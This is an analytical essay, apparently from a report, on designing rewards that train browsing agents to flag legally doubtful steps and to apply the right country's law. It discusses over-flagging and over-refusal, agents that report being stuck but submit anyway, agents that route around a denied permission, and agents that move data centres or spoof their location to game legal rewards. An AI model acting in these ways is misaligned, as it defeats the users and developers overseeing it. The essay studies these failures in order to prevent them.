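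Skipping also loses little when the agent has a good lawful substitute. For a hiking website, it could replace a photograph of doubtful legal status with one that is lawful to use in every country on the list. Suppose the substitute is worth 0.9 in every task. An agent that always chose it would earn 0.9 per task, while one that knew the applicable law would average 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97. Following the strictest law would then lose 0.07 per task instead of 0.7. A historian who needs to quote Navalny's own account of his life has no comparable substitute for the memoir.

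## Rewarding the agent for saying it is unsure: the abstention experiments

Default-law and strictest-law labelling both give every step a definite label, even when a lawyer would be unsure. A developer could instead reward the agent for flagging a doubtful step and letting someone else decide. The closest evidence on how this reward would affect the agent comes from experiments that train language models to withhold an answer, state their confidence, or ask a question before acting.

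### Scoring "I don't know"

Language models often guess when they don't know a fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute much of this to how people score the models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined worked this way.

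Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A model whose answer is right with probability *c* then expects

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *c* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 at a threshold of 0.9. The worked example's penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds, which matches the earlier result that taking a step beats skipping it only when *p* is below one third.

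Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence as a number. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and earns

*a* − (*q* − *a*)²

where *a* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. A model that is right half the time averages 0.25 if it states 0.5, but 0 if it always claims certainty. Damani and colleagues prove that the average reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true chance of being right.

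In one experiment, a model with seven billion parameters was trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, both to answer correctly and to state its confidence accurately. These questions normally require facts from two paragraphs. A third of them kept both paragraphs, a third lost one and a third lost both, so the model often lacked information it needed. The average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the same model trained only to be correct. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively. A similar experiment on mathematics reduced the gap from 0.26 to 0.10. On six sets of unfamiliar questions, the model trained on HotpotQA still had a gap of 0.21, compared with 0.46 when trained only to be correct.

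In the same way, a browsing agent could state its confidence that a step is lawful. The developer could then decide after training how much doubt should trigger a flag, and set a different level for posting private details than for saving a newspaper article.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses only three reward values: +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this makes abstaining the better choice whenever the chance of being right is below one half. Wei and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on factual questions with retrieved documents. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. When abstaining was scored the same as a wrong answer, the model almost never abstained, and it got 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong.

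They also varied the reward for abstaining, which is close to varying the 0.4 for a flag.

| Reward for abstaining | Right answers | Wrong answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 cut wrong answers by 3.6 percentage points but cost 6.1 points of right answers.

### Agents that ask before acting

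Many of a browsing agent's doubts arise only after it has started work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in this situation, using 300 programming and database tasks with three to five gaps deliberately put in each. The gaps were missing facts that the agent needed, such as the cut-off time for a "quick pit stop", and instructions that were ambiguous or contradicted one another. The agents could ask questions through a tool, which supplied the answer if the question addressed one of the gaps and otherwise returned "irrelevant question".

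Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it was given all the information in advance. When it had to decide for itself when to ask, it solved 39.3%, the best result of the four models tested. No model solved more than 9.4% of the programming tasks. Newer models may do better, but a model that can do a task with full information may still fail to notice when some is missing.

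Trinh and colleagues then trained a model with 32 billion parameters to ask questions. The model earned 0.3 for each question about a real gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and received a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, although they tested it on only 30 new tasks of each type. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa.

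These experiments concern factual answers, mathematics and task details, so applying them to legality is an inference. The grader knows the answer to a trivia question, and Trinh and colleagues kept only gaps with a single clear resolution, but a disputed legal question may not have a clear answer yet.

### What a fixed payment for flags teaches

In the worked example, a flag earns 0.4 whether the step is lawful or not. Taking the step earns 1 − 3*p* on average, so flagging is better when

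0.4 > 1 − 3*p*, or *p* > 0.2

An agent with no information about the place has *p* = 0.3 in every task, so it flags every time and averages 0.4 instead of 0.1. If the reward for flagging is *f*, the agent flags when *p* is above (1 − *f*)/3, so a larger reward makes it flag at lower levels of doubt. The threshold is 0.3 when *f* = 0.1 and 0.1 when *f* = 0.7.

The reward for asking also changes what the agent does when a step's legality is clear. Skipping a step earns 0, which is always less than the 0.4 for asking, so the agent never simply declines. Suppose a user tells it to sign in with a stolen password. The step is certainly unlawful, but the agent earns most by asking whether to go ahead, and the user will probably say yes, having already requested it.

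### Paying only for warranted flags

To avoid this, the developer can reward a flag only when the step's legality was really in doubt, and penalize other flags. In the table, a warranted flag still scores 0.4 and a needless one scores -0.2.

| Step | Take it | Skip it | Flag, fixed payment | Flag, paid only if warranted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly lawful (*p* = 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Slightly doubtful (*p* = 0.1) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
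| Doubtful (*p* = 0.3) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Clearly unlawful (*p* = 1) | −2 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The agent now declines the stolen password, because skipping earns more than either alternative. For steps that are genuinely in doubt, the threshold stays at 0.2. If the agent puts the chance that a flag is warranted at *w*, flagging earns an average of 0.4*w* − 0.2(1 − *w*) = 0.6*w* − 0.2. Flagging is better than skipping only when *w* is above one third.

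*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on a similar scheme. On an unanswerable question, the model earned 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it correctly explained what was missing. A second model checked the explanation against a reference. On an answerable question, "I don't know" received a penalty of 1. Without this penalty, the trained model withheld an answer to 36.2% of the answerable questions. With it, the model withheld an answer to 20.4%, close to the 18.8% before training.

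The penalty also had a drawback, since abstentions on unanswerable questions fell from 82.4% to 68.1%. But the model's explanations improved during training. The share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained and correctly identified the problem rose from 0.6% before training to 55.1% after.

To apply such a scheme to legality, the labeller has to judge each flag by what the agent could observe. If the agent's input doesn't include the user's location, the agent is right to ask for it, even if the labeller can see that the user is in London and finds the law clear. Penalising the question would teach the agent to guess.

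The developer could also base the payment on what an answer would be worth. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that asks about an unclear request only when the expected benefit of asking, minus its cost, exceeds the benefit of acting at once. Suppose that the user's reply would settle whether the step is lawful, and that the interruption costs 0.3. After the reply, the agent takes the step if it is lawful and skips it otherwise, so asking is worth

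(1 − *p*) − 0.3 = 0.7 − *p*

Asking is then worth more than taking the step immediately when *p* is above 0.15, and more than skipping it when *p* is below 0.7. At *p* = 0.3, asking is worth 0.4, the same as the fixed reward. At *p* = 0.9, the agent would skip the step without asking the user. The formula only works if the user's reply can settle the question, which depends on the kind of doubt the agent has.

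### A missing fact, unsettled law and conflicting laws

Sometimes the law is clear but the agent lacks a fact it needs to apply it. An agent running in Britain that is about to save 400 newspaper articles may not know whether the user wants them for non-commercial research. In a useful flag, the agent asks this question, which the user can answer in a few words, and explains that it can save the articles for such research but that a company would probably need a licence.

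A grader can check this kind of flag fairly reliably. The developer takes a task with a known label, removes one fact from the instructions, and rewards the agent if it asks for that fact. The grader then supplies the fact and checks that the agent acts on it. The grader should also try several plausible values for the fact to confirm that the label changes. Asking where the user is before opening a weather forecast would fail this test, because opening the forecast is lawful in every likely location.

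In other cases the facts are known, but the courts have not decided whether the step is lawful. In late 2026, they had still not settled whether an agent running on its provider's servers may click inside a customer's Amazon account. Asking for the user's country would not resolve that. A useful flag includes the open question, the closest ruling and its date, whether the user or the provider bears the risk, and a safer alternative, such as letting the user make the click. The user can accept the risk, but this does not make the step lawful.

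The grader has no right answer to compare with a flag that the law is unsettled. It can still check that the ruling cited in the flag exists, that the flag describes it accurately, and that no later decision has settled the matter. The developer could also ask several lawyers to label the step separately. If nearly all of them agree, the flag is probably unnecessary.

Finally, two laws may both apply and require opposite things, as when an American court orders a French company to send documents that a French statute forbids it to send. In such a conflict, both laws apply even when the agent knows every relevant fact. A missing fact can look like a conflict. An agent that does not know whether its user is in Moscow or New York can find two different rules on opening Navalny's memoir, but perhaps only one applies.

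When an agent flags a conflict, it should name both laws, the facts that make each one apply, and any way of complying with both. For the French documents, one way could be a treaty procedure that the statute permits. The agent should also send the flag to somebody who can act on it, probably the company's lawyers rather than the employee who typed the request. A grader can check the flag by labeling the step once under each law and confirming that both laws apply and that the two duties are incompatible. If one law forbids the step and the other merely permits it, skipping the step complies with both, and the agent should tell the user so in the flag.

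Of these doubts, the experiments came closest to testing the kind caused by a missing fact. Damani and colleagues created uncertainty by removing paragraphs, and Trinh and colleagues by removing details that their question tool could restore. Their results give much less reason to expect an agent to learn to recognise unsettled law.

### Flagging everything

An agent rewarded too much for caution may abstain even when it could have answered correctly. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics, with one reward for "I don't know" and another for a right answer. Before training, the model solved about 70% of the problems it attempted. When the reward for "I don't know" was higher than the average reward for an attempt, the model could end up answering at most 20% of new problems, so it was probably abstaining on many that it could have solved.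 Too high a reward for flagging could lead an agent to flag plainly lawful steps, much as refusal spread to harmless prompts in the over-refusal experiments.

Finely adjusting the reward for abstaining may not help. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) repeated the TruthRL training with five abstention rewards. When the reward rose from −1 to −0.9, the share of questions the model answered dropped abruptly, and further increases up to 0 made little difference. Wei and colleagues saw a more gradual change, so a developer can't assume either pattern.

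An agent that flags everything may also be hard to retrain. Many of these methods sample several responses to the same prompt and reinforce those that earn more than the group's average. If every response is a flag and every flag earns the same reward, none beats the average and the model learns nothing. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) notes that several teams have reported an "abstention trap" or vanishing gradients.

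Penalizing needless flags reduces the danger only if the penalty is large enough. Under the rewards and penalties that Trinh and colleagues used for each question, an agent gains from asking as long as more than one question in four addresses a real gap. That may be acceptable when software answers the questions, but a person who had to read four flags to find one that mattered would soon lose patience.

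### Flagging and then proceeding anyway

An agent can also recognise a problem and carry on. In 45% of the Claude Opus 4.6 failures that Trinh and colleagues categorised as "alignment", the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

A careless reward would encourage this. Suppose the developer adds the payment for the flag to the reward for the step. An agent that flags and then takes the step without waiting earns

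0.4 + (1 − 3*p*)

which is 0.5 at *p* = 0.3, more than the 0.4 for stopping. Continuing adds to the total whenever *p* is below one third. The developer should therefore pay for the flag only if the agent leaves the step alone until it receives a reply.

The labeller should also distinguish a reply that supplies the missing fact from one that doesn't. If the user answers that the 400 articles are for unpaid research at a university, the agent can save them. If the user only types "go ahead", the agent has learned nothing about the purpose, and *p* is still 0.3.

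*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, observes that agents look for other ways to finish a task after somebody denies them permission. This is often helpful, but an agent forbidden to save an article from a newspaper's website could fetch the same text from an archive. If the user objected to copying the article at all, the labeller should penalise the second attempt too.

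### Users who approve without reading

A flag protects nobody if the user approves the action without reading the flag. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on people's files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users had turned on automatic approval to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not explain what the action would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that people who approve one request after another may be tired or short of time, so developers should not treat their approvals as a preference.

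Users who do read the prompts may still lack the information to decide. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes prompts that ask "Allow this action?" without any context, so the user is essentially guessing. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. The prompt "Save this article?" has this problem, because the legality of saving the article can depend on what the agent later does with the copy.

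If users approve every flag, the agent takes the step in every task. Its average reward under the applicable law is then 0.1, the same as if it had never flagged, and users are also interrupted. The developer would not see this in the training records, where each flag still earns 0.4.

The simplest improvement is for the agent to ask less often. It can ask for the user's country once at the start of a job, and send one flag for all 400 articles instead of one for each. The developer can also test whether people read the flags by running trials that include some flags a careful user would reject.

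### Leaving a disputed step unlabelled

A labeller who can't decide whether a step was lawful may leave the label blank. This can still favour the step, because the agent is rewarded for completing the task. Suppose that completion earns 1, and that saving the articles raises the chance of completion from 50% to 80%. Without a legal label, saving them raises the expected reward by 0.3, whether the chance that it is illegal is 10% or 90%. Flagging the uncertainty earns nothing and delays the work, so the agent learns to save the articles.

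Kalai and colleagues' result about right-or-wrong grading predicts this, since a score for success alone never favours abstaining. Liang and colleagues provide some experimental support. When they left unanswerable questions out of the training, the model's accuracy on answerable questions was 67.5%, compared with 57.2% for the full method, but it abstained on only 4.4% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 68.1%. A developer who tested both models only on answerable questions would have thought the first was better. Leaving disputed steps unlabelled similarly removes the examples from which an agent could learn when to flag.

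A process reward model trained on the remaining labels would still score every step it is given, including disputed ones, and it may have trouble distinguishing a disputed act of copying from thousands of lawful ones.

The labeller could instead record an estimate of *p*, from which the developer can calculate the reward for taking the step. At *p* = 0.4 this reward is −0.2, while a flag that correctly identifies the open question earns 0.4. The estimate may well be wrong, but leaving the label blank also implies an estimate. If the training software treats a blank as 0, taking the step earns the same legal reward as it would at *p* = 1/3, and the reward for completing the task then favours taking it.

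## Labels that depend on a stated place: the legal alignment proposal

An agent that flags a missing country has to interrupt the user to ask for it. A developer can often supply the country beforehand through place-conditioned labelling, which means writing the relevant places into each training task and labelling every step by the law that those places make applicable. This method extends *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, in which Kolt and colleagues discuss how an AI system should work out which country's law to follow but do not propose rewards for individual steps.

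### How a system could choose a jurisdiction

Kolt and colleagues list jurisdiction first in their table of design decisions for aligning a system with legal rules. The applicable law could depend on where the system operates, or on the location of its servers, its developer, deployer or user, or the people its actions affect. They would choose among these using conflict of laws, the principles courts apply when a case is connected to several places. The result depends partly on the kind of action, so two steps in one task can fall under different laws. For example, the location of the agent's computer matters most when the agent copies an article, but the engineer's home may matter more when the agent builds a file on her.

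The legal alignment proposal leaves open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should have the authority to decide which law applies. Users can make that choice only for some laws. A customer and a shop can usually agree which country's law governs their contract, but a historian in Moscow cannot escape the Russian search law by choosing the law of New York.

Kolt and colleagues describe a system that determines the jurisdiction when it acts. It could use real-time geolocation, information about the user or deployer, and agreements that name a jurisdiction, then query a regularly updated knowledge base of that country's law. The developer could also put rules for choosing the jurisdiction in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, such as "For copying, apply the law of the country where your computer is." They consider it critical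 to test whether systems choose the correct jurisdiction in practice.

The closest thing to step labels in the legal alignment proposal is a suggestion that people annotate legal data to help systems judge whether a proposed action complies with the law. The proposal does not include a method for turning those annotations into rewards.

### From stated places to a reward

Under place-conditioned labelling, each task states the locations of the user, the agent's computer and any other relevant party, along with facts such as the user's purpose. The labeller labels each step once per country, as if that country's law applied. Lawyers write a table showing which of the locations determine the applicable law for each kind of step. The training software uses this table to find which countries' laws apply, and computes the reward from only the labels for those countries.

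If several laws apply, the step is lawful only if all of them permit it, so its reward is

*r* = min *r*ⱼ, for all countries *j* in *A*

where *A* is the set of countries whose laws apply and *r*ⱼ is the reward under the law of country *j*. With the worked example's values, taking the step earns −2 if any applicable law forbids it and +1 otherwise.

The proposal takes the minimum only over countries with a relevant connection, whereas strictest-law labelling takes it over every country on its list. If an Ohio company's agent builds a file on an engineer in Ohio, French data protection law does not affect the reward. Taking the minimum still cannot resolve a conflict in which one applicable law requires what another forbids, so the agent needs to flag those steps.

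Keeping the country labels separate from the table also makes corrections easier. If a court rules that the user's location governs some kind of step, the developer changes one entry in the table and recomputes the rewards. If Britain amends its data-mining exception, the developer changes only the British labels.

### Paired tasks

An agent that is told the place can still learn to ignore it or to rely on the wrong one. Suppose a company asks an agent to save 400 newspaper articles, count certain terms and return only the counts. Assume for simplicity that only the law of the place of copying matters, and that British law forbids the copying while Japanese law permits it.

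| User | Agent's computer | Applicable law | Reward for saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | London | United Kingdom | −2 |
| London | Tokyo | Japan | +1 |
| Tokyo | London | United Kingdom | −2 |
| Tokyo | Tokyo | Japan | +1 |

If the training data contained only the first and last rows, the agent could earn the maximum reward by saving the articles whenever the user was in Tokyo. Across all four rows, that habit averages (0 + 0 − 2 + 1) / 4 = −0.25, while an agent that looks at the computer's location averages 0.5. The first two rows have the same instructions and pages and differ only in one stated place, so only that place can explain the difference in reward.

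The developer should also vary language separately from place, because the language of a prompt already affects which country's rules models assume. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts about matters such as taxes and unemployment insurance, in English and in Chinese, without naming a country. When the system prompt required a single answer, 74.5% of the responses to English prompts assumed American rules, and 53.3% of the responses to Chinese prompts assumed China's. Language shifted the assumptions in the same direction for all seven models, whether American or Chinese companies had developed them.

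Wang and Suresh did not test prompts that name a country, so their results do not show that language would override a stated place. But if every training task set in Japan were in Japanese, the agent could keep relying on language and earn full reward. It might then apply Japanese law for a Japanese speaker whose agent runs in London. Some pairs should therefore combine Japanese instructions with a computer in London, and English instructions with one in Tokyo.

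Other pairs should change the place without changing the label. Opening a weather forecast is lawful in both Moscow and New York, and signing in with a stolen password is unlawful in both. Without such examples, an agent might learn to stop at any mention of Moscow.

The text of a task can also give away the answer. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026), which tests models on court records from several countries, warns that an input may already contain part of the label. If only the British tasks included a page about section 29A, the agent could rely on that page and ignore the stated place.

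### Countries left out of training

An agent could do well on London and Tokyo by memorising a label for each city. To check for this, a developer could leave Singapore out of training and test the agent on it. The agent cannot deduce Singapore's copyright law from Japan's, so it must already know that law or look it up. The developer could run the test with and without the statute, and accept a flag as a good response when the agent has no reliable source.

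An invented country would be a stricter test, since the agent cannot have read about it. The developer would write two versions of a short statute, one permitting the copying and one forbidding it, and run the same task under each. The score would be the share of pairs in which the agent gets both versions right. An agent that always copies the articles would get half of the individual tasks right but none of the pairs, and one that chooses at random would get a quarter of the pairs right on average.

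*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tested whether agents given harmless requests would make tool calls that broke EU law. The agents complied more when given the text of the relevant regulation, but still not fully.

The developer should also keep all versions of a task together when splitting the data into training and test sets, because an agent trained on the London version could recognise the Tokyo version in the test. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that asks the same legal questions under Chinese, Californian and German law, does this. But all three jurisdictions appear in its training data, and most of the legal issues in the test probably do too, because it has seven sets of facts for each of its 55 issues. Small models trained on this data became much better at citing the right law, but this does not show that they could handle the law of a fourth place.

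### When the stated place is wrong

In the worked example, an agent that knows the correct places takes the step only in the 70% of tasks where it is lawful, and averages 0.7.

Now suppose that the stated place reverses the legal answer in 10% of tasks, in the same proportion for lawful and unlawful steps. The agent takes 90% of the lawful steps, which are 63% of all tasks, and 10% of the unlawful ones, which are 3%. Its average reward is

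0.63 × 1 + 0.03 × (−2) = 0.57

If the share of reversed answers is *e*, the average is 0.7 − 1.3*e*. An agent that knows nothing about the place and always takes the step averages 0.1, and the average falls to that level only when *e* reaches about 46%. A stated location can therefore be useful even if it is fairly unreliable. Many wrong locations also do no harm because they are in the right country. If the stated location is Osaka and the computer is in Tokyo, for example, Japanese law still applies.

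The more harmful errors may also be more common, because people have more reason to hide their location when their own country forbids a step. They can do this with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their connection appear to come from another country. The average would be 0.7 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 if all the reversed answers made unlawful steps look lawful, and 0.6 if they all made lawful steps look unlawful.

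An agent trained only on correctly stated places would learn to trust them completely. The developer could instead state the wrong place at a realistic rate and compute the reward from the true one. With 10% of answers reversed, a step that looks lawful is actually unlawful in 0.03 / 0.66 ≈ 4.5% of cases, and the average reward for taking it is still about 0.86. But if the penalty were 50, as it might be for publishing somebody's private details, the average would be about −1.3, and the agent would learn not to take the step based on the stated place alone.

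In some tasks the place is unknown, as when an engineer's profile lists only her employer. The task should then give the place as "unknown", and the training data needs enough of these tasks for the agent to learn to flag that the place is missing.

### Language models as labellers

Lawyers would need a long time to label many kinds of step under the laws of many countries, so a developer may want a language model to do some of the work. CrossLex gives the most direct evidence on whether a model could do this. In one of its scenarios, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. In China the contract may be valid only if a guardian ratifies it, in California the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany a legal representative may have to approve it.

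In the first task, the model answers a multiple-choice question under the law of one named jurisdiction. In the hardest task, it has to match each of the three jurisdictions to the right conclusion from a pool.

| Model | Correct with one named jurisdiction | All three matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 43.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 40.5% |
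| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 12.1% |

A developer should therefore ask for one country's label at a time rather than for a complete table.

Some of the drop may come from trouble with the answer format rather than confusion about the law. In the matching task, GPT-5.6 chose the right conclusion for California only 46.6% of the time, while a much weaker model with eight billion parameters did so 64.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 also tended to get a question entirely right or entirely wrong, as might happen if the format were the problem.

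The near-perfect scores in the first column probably overstate how well models would label real steps. Yang and colleagues kept a question only if three models agreed on both the answer and the supporting law, which removes many of the questions that models find hard. Legal reviewers then checked the remaining questions. The questions cover contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law, but not copyright or data protection.

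Accuracy can also vary by country. When questions named one jurisdiction, Qwen3-8B answered 94.8% correctly for China but only 57.1% for Germany. A developer who used it as a labeller and checked only its average accuracy could miss that many of the German labels were wrong. Even the strongest models often failed to cite the right provisions. GPT-5.6 scored 60.0% on a measure that combines how many of its citations were correct and how many of the required ones it included, so a person checking its labels would often have to look up the relevant provisions themselves.

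The Canadian and Quebec compliance system described in *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* classified all 15 test texts correctly. With so few texts, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 80% to 100%. Its scores, which range from 0 to 1, varied little when it scored three of the texts five times each, with an average standard deviation of 0.03.

The test was easy, though. A language model had written the texts as statements by fictional governments, and most of the violations were obvious, such as a total embargo on medicine for civilians. None of the texts was a borderline case, and no independent annotator checked the labels. The system gave the model the same short summary of its legal documents for every text instead of looking up the relevant provisions. These results are little evidence of whether it could label a disputed browsing step, even in Canada.

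A labelling system also has to determine which country's law applies. Ma, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints*, tested a related skill on 60 cases in private international law (also called conflict of laws). They restricted what the model could write and used software to check the result against the rules. The full set of restrictions and checks gave better results. This is some support for putting the rules for choosing a law in an explicit table instead of relying on a model's judgement.

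### The nearest training run

No published training run appears to reward an agent's steps using legality labels that vary with the stated place. In the closest work, *Context Reasoner*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to judge cases under the GDPR, the EU's AI Act or HIPAA, an American medical privacy law. Each question named the law, and the model received a reward of 1 for correctly answering whether the law permitted the conduct, prohibited it or did not apply, and 0 otherwise.

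Training on a stronger model's worked answers raised average accuracy from 79.71% to 87.36%. Reinforcement learning with the reward then raised it to 88.29%, a gain of less than one percentage point.

The answer "not applicable" matters for labels that depend on place, because the model has to decide whether a law covers the case. But none of the GDPR cases had that answer, so the training could not have taught the model when the GDPR does not apply. Hu and colleagues rewarded the model for judging other people's conduct, so an agent could learn to judge cases correctly and still take an unlawful step to finish its own task.

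### Keeping the law up to date

Every stored label can go out of date, and place-conditioned labelling multiplies the number of labels to maintain. Kolt and colleagues note that developers will have to update both the legal resources a system uses and the tests of its compliance. Some methods can be updated faster than others, and changing a system prompt or an output filter can cost much less than further training.

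A developer could therefore use training mainly to teach the agent to consult a knowledge base, and keep the details of each country's law there. Some pairs would then have the same place but different entries. The agent would earn +1 for saving the articles when the entry for Britain permits it, and −2 when a revised entry forbids it. If the law changed after training, the developer could update the entry without retraining the agent. But the agent would depend on that entry, so a mistake in it could affect every task in the country.

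### Agents that choose a convenient place

If the reward depends on the place, an agent that can influence the place has a reason to do so. Suppose it can choose which data centre it runs in. In London it earns 0 for skipping the articles and −2 for saving them. If it moves to Tokyo first, it earns +1 for saving them, so training would teach it to move.

Moving the copying to another country may change which law applies, as the reasoning in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* suggests. But if the agent stays in London and sends its requests through a server in Tokyo, the newspaper sees a Japanese address, while the copies are still made in London and governed by British law. The developer should therefore compute the reward from its own records of where the computer was, and prevent the agent from editing the places stated in the task.

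It is harder to decide whether to reward an agent for actually moving to a place where the step is lawful. Kolt and colleagues warn that systems could learn to exploit legal loopholes, but add that lawyers routinely do this for their clients. A developer might allow the move when the agent is counting words but forbid it when the agent is collecting data about people, because their protection should not depend on where the agent chooses to run. Kolt and colleagues also recommend having testers search for failures that benchmarks miss. Here, testers could let the agent choose where it runs and see whether it moves only when a step is unlawful where it started.

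Users can exploit the stated place too. If the agent refuses to save the articles in London, a user can type that the agent is running in Tokyo. The developer can check that claim against its records. A claim about the user's location is harder to check, and an agent trained to accept every such claim would let users choose which country's law it follows. The developer could compare the claim with the account's billing country and have the agent flag a mismatch, but this would also flag travellers who state their location truthfully.
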